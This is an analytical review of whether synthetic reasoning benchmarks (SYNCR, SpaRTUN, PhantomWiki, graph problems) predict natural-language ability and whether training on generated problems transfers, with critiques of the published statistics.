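In *SYNCR*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions about simulated and real videos. The synthetic benchmark has 4,000 questions, each about two to four simulated videos. Its eight tasks include putting shuffled clips in order, matching the timing of different camera views and identifying the fastest object. The questions about real videos came from two sets in another benchmark, MVU-Eval. The models' average SYNCR scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores on the temporal reasoning set and 0.92 with their scores on the video comparison set.

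These results depend on visual perception as well as reasoning, and they do not directly measure how well generated sentences represent natural ones. A simulated collision also shares many visual features with a real one. The figures are lower by Liu and colleagues' measure, Kendall's τ, which is 0.73 and 0.78 for the published scores, just below the threshold for high concurrence. Much of the agreement comes from the contrast between weak and strong models. Among the eight models with the highest SYNCR scores, τ is only 0.25 for temporal reasoning and 0.37 for comparison. This is a small sample, however, and one model, InternVL3.5 38B, causes much of the disagreement.

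### General ability as an explanation for agreement

Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that a general ability to understand video could produce these correlations even if SYNCR did not measure the skill of reasoning across several videos. If that general ability correlated at 0.93 with scores on each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.86.

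Ghazanfari and colleagues controlled for model size, one source of general ability, and the correlations fell only to 0.78 and 0.87. But size is a poor measure of ability among these models. LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion parameters, scored 25.2% on SYNCR, close to chance, while Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion, scored 32.9%. Controlling for size would therefore leave in place most of any effect that general ability has on the correlations.

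If SYNCR measures distinct skills, scores on each task should agree best with scores on real-footage questions that require the same skill. Putting clips in order is a temporal task, yet its scores have a τ of 0.73 with the real questions on temporal reasoning and 0.80 with those on comparison. With 17 models, that difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that the task measures a specifically temporal skill. This one task also agrees with the real-footage results about as well as the average of all eight tasks does, so the strong correlations do not show that the other seven measure what their names suggest. On the task of finding the fastest object, none of the 17 models scored above 30%, where guessing gives 25%, so its scores are almost no evidence of which model is better at judging speed.

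## Whether training on synthetic problems improves natural-language reasoning

Generators can also supply training questions, so developers want to know whether training a model on generated problems improves its reasoning about natural text. Answering this requires comparing the same model with and without that training, so rankings of methods cannot settle it.

### A controlled test of training transfer

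A convincing experiment compares three copies of one starting model: a copy left unchanged, a reasoning copy trained on the synthetic problems, and a control copy. The control copy trains on the same amount of material in the same format, but its questions require no reasoning. In bAbI's football story, for example, the reasoning copy would practise on "Where is the football?" and the control copy on "Where is Joe?", with the same sentences and the same one-word answers. All three then answer questions about text that people wrote.

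If A₀, A_c and A_s are the scores of the untrained, control and reasoning copies on the natural test, then

A_s − A₀ = (A_c − A₀) + (A_s − A_c).

The left side is the total gain. The first bracket is the gain from learning the form of the task, such as how to present an answer and which words to expect. Only the second bracket is evidence that practice in reasoning helped. If the three copies score 40%, 52% and 55%, the total gain is 15 points, but only 3 of those points come from practice in reasoning. An experiment without a control copy measures only the total gain.

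### Generated scenes and descriptions of real pictures

Spatial language provided an early test. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning*, built SpaRTUN, the benchmark of objects in boxes, as a source of training data. Its generator starts from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture and the relations between them. It then

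1. calculates how the objects in each box are arranged and adds relations between the boxes,
2. looks for a chain of relations from which a rule-based reasoner can derive a new relation between the objects at its two ends,
3. prints the chain as a story, along with some distractors,
4. asks about the two objects.

For example, if A is inside X, X is in front of Y, and Y contains B, the reasoner derives that A is in front of B. If A is inside X and X contains C, those facts don't determine where A is relative to C, so the program discards that chain.

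The generator also varies its wording, so that "above" may become "over" or "north". This merges two frames of reference, as StepGame does, but it exposes a model to more of the expressions people use.

To test on natural language, Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi created ReSQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that three students wrote about existing descriptions of real pictures. One description mentions a grey car in front of a house with plants on its balcony, and the question is whether the plants are in front of the car. Some questions also need common sense, such as knowing that a lamp hanging from the ceiling is above everything else in the room.

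In the experiments, BERT was trained on a synthetic dataset and then on the target benchmark's training questions. The first row shows the results for BERT without the synthetic stage. SpartQA-Human contains stories and questions that people wrote in the style of the synthetic SpartQA.

| Accuracy (%) after extra training on | ReSQ | SpartQA-Human, yes/no | SpartQA-Human, name the relation | StepGame, 5 hops | StepGame, 10 hops |
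|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4 | 49.7 | 18.2 | 57.6 | 33.6 |
| Synthetic SpartQA | 55.1 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 68.4 | 44.0 |
| StepGame | 60.1 | 44.1 | 11.7 | – | – |
| SpaRTUN, fewer expressions | 58.0 | 44.8 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 42.7 |
| SpaRTUN | 63.6 | 48.3 | 50.6 | 70.3 | 45.7 |
| Always the commonest answer | 50.2 | 53.6 | 24.5 | – | – |
| People | 90.4 | 90.7 | 95.2 | – | – |

Training on SpaRTUN raised accuracy on ReSQ by 6.2 points, and training on StepGame raised it by 2.7 points. ReSQ has 610 test questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The gain from SpaRTUN is therefore probably real, but the gain from StepGame could be due to chance.

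The version of SpaRTUN with fewer expressions keeps the reasoning but removes much of the varied language, which is nearly the reverse of the controlled design above. Training on it added only 0.7 points on ReSQ but 9.1 on ten-hop StepGame, where the full version added 12.1. Varied wording therefore accounts for most of the gain on natural descriptions but little of the gain on long generated chains. BERT may have learned more about useful spatial vocabulary than about reasoning over real scenes, especially since ReSQ questions need at most two hops.

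The results on SpartQA-Human are less consistent. Training on SpaRTUN raised the number of relations BERT named correctly from 14 to 39 out of 77. But BERT had only 149 human-written training questions of this type, and without the synthetic data it did worse than always giving the most common answer would have. On yes-or-no questions, every synthetic dataset lowered accuracy.

### Extracting facts before reasoning about them

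BERT had to read the text and reason about it in one step. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Disentangling Extraction and Reasoning in Multi-hop Spatial Reasoning*, tested whether separating reading from reasoning helps. One of their systems, PistaQ, uses trained networks to extract relations from the text and passes these relations to the rule-based reasoner. Another, SREQA, is a single network with separate layers for extraction and reasoning. Their short account of the same work, *Dual-Phase Models for Extracting Information and Symbolic Reasoning*, gives these results.

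| Accuracy on yes/no questions (%) | SpaRTUN | SpartQA-Human | ReSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.8 | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| BERT with extra SpaRTUN training | – | 49.0 | 63.6 |
| SREQA | 88.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| SREQA with extra SpaRTUN training | – | 47.0 | 69.5 |
| PistaQ | 96.4 | 75.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 with worked reasoning | – | 62.9 | 67.1 |

PistaQ did best on both sets of box stories, but on descriptions of real pictures it scored lower than always giving the most common answer would. Its reasoner lacks commonsense knowledge and cannot recover from a misread sentence. One description mentions two beds with a picture on the wall above them, and the question is whether the beds are below the picture. The extraction network did not link the text's two mentions of the beds, so the reasoner found no support for the relation and answered "no". With GPT-3.5 doing the extraction, the same reasoner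 answered correctly.

Training on SpaRTUN's synthetic questions helped both networks learn from ReSQ's roughly one thousand natural-language training questions, but it could not replace them. It raised SREQA's score on ReSQ by 16 points and BERT's by much less. After training on SpaRTUN alone, BERT scored 49.2% and SREQA 53.3%, while always giving the most common answer scores 50.2%.

These models are now several generations old, and some later systems separate the stages without extra training. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model to list all the relations in a story. A search program then finds every path between the two entities in the question, and a reasoner works through each path separately, so an error on one path does not affect the others. The method improved on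 earlier ones by up to 21.3% across four datasets of family and spatial relations. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, models first convert the text into a grid. This step improved Qwen3-32B's overall accuracy by up to 8%, mainly because the model extracted the relations more accurately while building the grid.

Other successors do test whether training transfers. *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025) trains models on spatial instructions generated from templates and tests them on instructions that people wrote. It lists as a limitation that its training data lacks linguistic variety, ambiguity and noise. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trains models that process both images and text. On the MultiHopSpatial benchmark, its training raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion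 parameters from 38.6% to 49.4% on one-hop questions, from 34.9% to 39.4% on two-hop questions, and from 28.1% to 30.8% on three-hop questions. The gain shrinks with each added hop, so the model may have improved at judging single relations but not much at combining them.

### Practising on invented people

The image models in that study learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Generated problems suit this method because their answers are easy to check. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

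Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / stdev(R),

where Rᵢ is the reward for answer i and R stands for all the rewards in the group. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison, so the training set needs a range of difficulty.

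In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on questions from PhantomWiki, a generator of fictional worlds. Each of their worlds has 25 people, with template-written articles about their families, friends, jobs and hobbies. A question may ask for the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. In separate runs, they trained models on school maths problems from GSM-Infinite, and on family trees and knights-and-knaves puzzles from Reasoning Gym. Each training set had 10,000 questions.

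After training on synthetic datasets, the models were tested on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks based on real or rewritten Wikipedia material, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each prompt contained all the necessary paragraphs and some irrelevant ones, so the tests involved reading natural text. Four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters improved on all five benchmarks, whichever synthetic dataset they had trained on. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, improved most. Its word-overlap scores were 56% to 131% higher after training on PhantomWiki.

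Gains were less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, which were already strong. Because memory was limited, Kabra, Yin and colleagues trained these models with groups of eight and four answers instead of sixteen, and smaller groups make the comparison within each group noisier. But Phi-4-mini-reasoning also trained with groups of eight and still improved, so group size may not fully explain the weaker results.

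### Format and existing ability as rival explanations

A model could score higher on natural-language questions because it learned to format its answers properly. To test this, Kabra, Yin and colleagues trained the four small models with a reward only for marking the final answer in the required way, whether or not it was right. Qwen2.5-1.5B's HotpotQA score rose from 2 to 43. Comparing this model's score after training on synthetic problems with its untrained score would therefore greatly exaggerate how much its reasoning improved.

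Because the other three models already used the right format, Kabra, Yin and colleagues conclude that these models improved only by learning to combine facts. The figures support this better for some models than for others.

| Word-overlap score on HotpotQA | Untrained | Format reward only | Trained on GSM-Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 67 |

Qwen3-0.6B gained 12 points, and format training can explain about 2 of them. Qwen3-1.7B gained 7 points, but format training alone brought 5, and the remaining 2 are within the margin of error because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Unlike the control copy in the ideal experiment, the models in the format run also got no practice in finding single facts in a long prompt.

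Another possibility is that training brings out an ability the model already has. Researchers raised this possibility in 2025 while debating *spurious rewards*, which do not depend on whether an answer is right. Kabra, Yin and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues and Yue and colleagues for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge from earlier training. The format reward is spurious in this sense, and it produced a large gain in one of the four models.

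Kabra, Yin and colleagues reply that the trained models also improved on new fictional worlds, where memorised facts are useless, and on longer questions than any in their training. The trained models' reasoning on MuSiQue also contained more of the correct intermediate answers. These results are good evidence that better recall of facts is not the only cause. However, the models may already have been able to combine facts, and training may only have made them do so more reliably. That explanation would also fit the finding that many kinds of training material helped, from arithmetic to puzzles about liars.

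Repeated attempts offer a way to test for existing ability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of 64 tries succeeds (pass@64) is 96%. Training that raises p to 0.5 would increase the single-try score tenfold but add only 4 points to pass@64. A large rise in pass@k for large k is therefore better evidence than a rise in the single-try score that a model can solve problems it previously could not.

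*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) applied this measure to mathematics. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@k on hard maths benchmarks and on puzzles larger than those in training. Logic-RL (2025) also trained only on puzzles, but it mostly reported single-try scores on easier maths problems. Such scores cannot show whether a model has gained a new ability or uses an old one more reliably.

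These gains are in mathematics, where the text is usually short and the difficulty lies in the solution. They do not show that puzzle training helps a model read a long article. The transfer results that Stojanovski and colleagues report for Reasoning Gym are even further from natural text, because a program generates the test problems as well as the training problems. Training on algorithmic tasks improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%, and training on logic improved graph problems by 9.1%. The models also earned 0.2 points for the right format and 1 for the right answer, and their rewards jumped early in training as they learned the format.

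### Searching a fictional encyclopedia

In the PhantomWiki experiments, the prompt contained every document the model needed. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to find the fictional articles with a search engine. The model starts with only a question, writes search queries, reads the top results and decides whether to search again. The researchers trained four models on about 55,000 questions with up to seven hops, then tested them on six benchmarks based on Wikipedia.

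Two of these benchmarks, SynthWorlds-RM and SynthWorlds-SM, share the same network of facts, but the first uses real names and the second uses invented ones. A higher score with real names suggests that a model is partly answering from memory. The last two columns show this difference, calculated from the published scores.

| | HotpotQA, before → after | FRAMES, before → after | Mean of six, before → after | Advantage with real names, before | After |
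|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 → 61 | 13 → 27 | 22 → 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 → 64 | 16 → 35 | 26 → 48 | 8 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 → 56 | 7 → 23 | 9 → 35 | 5 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36 → 48 | 14 → 22 | 20 → 31 | 7 | 8 |

Every model improved on every benchmark, including Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained less consistently when all the documents were in the prompt. The gains are large partly because the untrained models were poor at searching. Some of Llama's 39-point gain on HotpotQA probably comes from learning to issue queries and present answers, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B's format training.

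The Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question had more hops, but Phi-4-mini did not. The trained Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell by only 1.9 points when Kabra, Selvam and colleagues pooled the documents of all six benchmarks into one noisier collection.

They also trained the models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the same method and search tool. On the three older benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 after this training and 52.2 after training in the fictional worlds. The comparison favours the real questions, because HotpotQA is one of the three tests and all three use the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. On the three newer benchmarks, training on real questions had no advantage for the Qwen models and a smaller one for Llama and Phi. It also increased Qwen2.5-3B's advantage with real names from 8 points to 11.

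Kabra, Selvam and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on remembered facts for real questions but must search to answer fictional ones. The results for the Qwen models fit this explanation well. Phi-4-mini gained 9 points with real names and 8 with invented ones, so it became better at searching but no less reliant on memory.

### Mixed gains from graph problems

Training on abstract problems about networks has been much less successful. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on generated questions about whether two points in a network are connected and which path between them is shortest. They tested the models on eight tasks that might draw on the same skills. These included StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, ExplaGraphs, which tests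 whether a model can tell if one statement supports another, and Proscript, which is about the steps in everyday activities.

The table shows Llama's results after training with rewards for correct steps as well as correct answers. The means in the second-to-last row are calculated from the published scores.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Worked solutions | GRPO | Worked solutions, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
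| Generated network problems | 23.2 | 73.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| StrategyQA | 72.2 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 50.8 | 29.6 | 50.9 | 37.7 |
| ExplaGraphs | 83.2 | 74.0 | 83.7 | 70.0 |
| Proscript | 55.4 | 46.0 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld planning | 7.4 | 20.2 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 45.3 | 40.5 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
| Reported average increase | – | 6.5 | 16.3 | 36.5 |

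The averages that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report are misleading because they are averages of the percentage change on each task. In the last column, Blocksworld planning rises from 7.4% to 37.0%, an increase of 400%, which adds 50 points to the average of eight tasks. Without Blocksworld, the average change would be negative, and the model's mean accuracy fell by almost 5 points. Blocksworld is also a formal puzzle, so the largest gain was not in reading natural text.

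Across the different kinds of training, accuracy on the network problems had a correlation of −0.336 with mean accuracy on the eight tasks. This does not show that better network reasoning harms a model, because the main results cover only sixteen combinations of model and training. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in five. The pattern also depends on the type of training. Learning from worked solutions raised the network scores but lowered mean accuracy on the eight tasks for both models, while GRPO alone left mean accuracy within about 1.5 points of the untrained score.

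Zhang, Wang and colleagues also broke StrategyQA questions into single steps to see whether Qwen could combine facts it knew. When the untrained model got every step right, it still gave the wrong final answer 25% of the time. This error rate fell to 21% after the best reinforcement learning and rose to 32% after training on worked solutions. The drop from 25% to 21% is small enough to be due to chance.

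Training on the synthetic problems helped even less when the model had already been trained on natural data. The researchers first trained Qwen on 300, 1,200 or 6,000 examples from six of the natural tasks, then trained it on the network problems with GRPO. The second stage raised the score in 6 of 18 comparisons, and none of the gains was statistically significant.

### Matching the practice to the test

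Kabra, Selvam and colleagues tested which features of their fictional questions mattered by changing the questions while keeping the articles the same. One training set had only chains of relations. Another mixed in comparisons, such as whether Alice's friend is older than Bob's sister. A third added conditions, such as a friend whose hobby is reading.

Training on plain chains improved overall performance at least as much as training on either mixture. Adding comparisons helped most on natural comparison questions, especially for Llama, which had been weak at them. Adding conditions made transfer worse because a rare hobby often identified the right article, so a model could paste the entire question into the search engine instead of breaking it into steps. The model then learned this shortcut, which fails on natural questions.

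This experiment nearly controls for format, because all three training sets use the same search tool, articles and form of answer. The differences in their results must therefore come from the questions. This means that what a model practises affects transfer, but the experiment does not measure how much of the total gain comes from format.

Transfer therefore seems most likely when a small model practises the steps the natural task requires, on questions that cannot be answered by a shortcut. Chaining facts about invented people takes steps similar to those in HotpotQA questions, while finding shortest paths through a network has little in common with answering StrategyQA questions. When unfamiliar wording is the main difficulty, as it probably was for BERT on ReSQ, varied language in the training data matters more than longer chains.

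### Training value and test validity

A dataset can be useful for training even if scores on it are poor evidence of natural-language reasoning. Kabra, Yin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on GSM-Infinite with supervised training on its worked solutions.

| | GSM-Infinite, untrained | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | HotpotQA, untrained | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
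|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 77 | 65 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 77 | 85 | 59 | 58 | 67 |

After training on worked solutions, both models solved 77% of new GSM-Infinite problems, but their HotpotQA scores were 18 points apart. Qwen3-0.6B scored higher on GSM-Infinite after training on worked solutions and higher on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning, so choosing between the two versions by GSM-Infinite score would have meant picking the one that did worse on HotpotQA.

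A gain on HotpotQA after training on GSM-Infinite shows that practice on the maths problems changed the model in a useful way, but not that GSM-Infinite tests reading. The gain could occur even if the benchmark had wrong labels or allowed shortcuts. Testing on fresh problems from the same generator rules out only some of these concerns. The search models of Kabra, Selvam and colleagues did as well in a new fictional world as in the one they trained on, and only slightly worse in a world ten times as large, so they had not simply memorised the people in the training world. However, the articles and questions in all these worlds came from the same templates.
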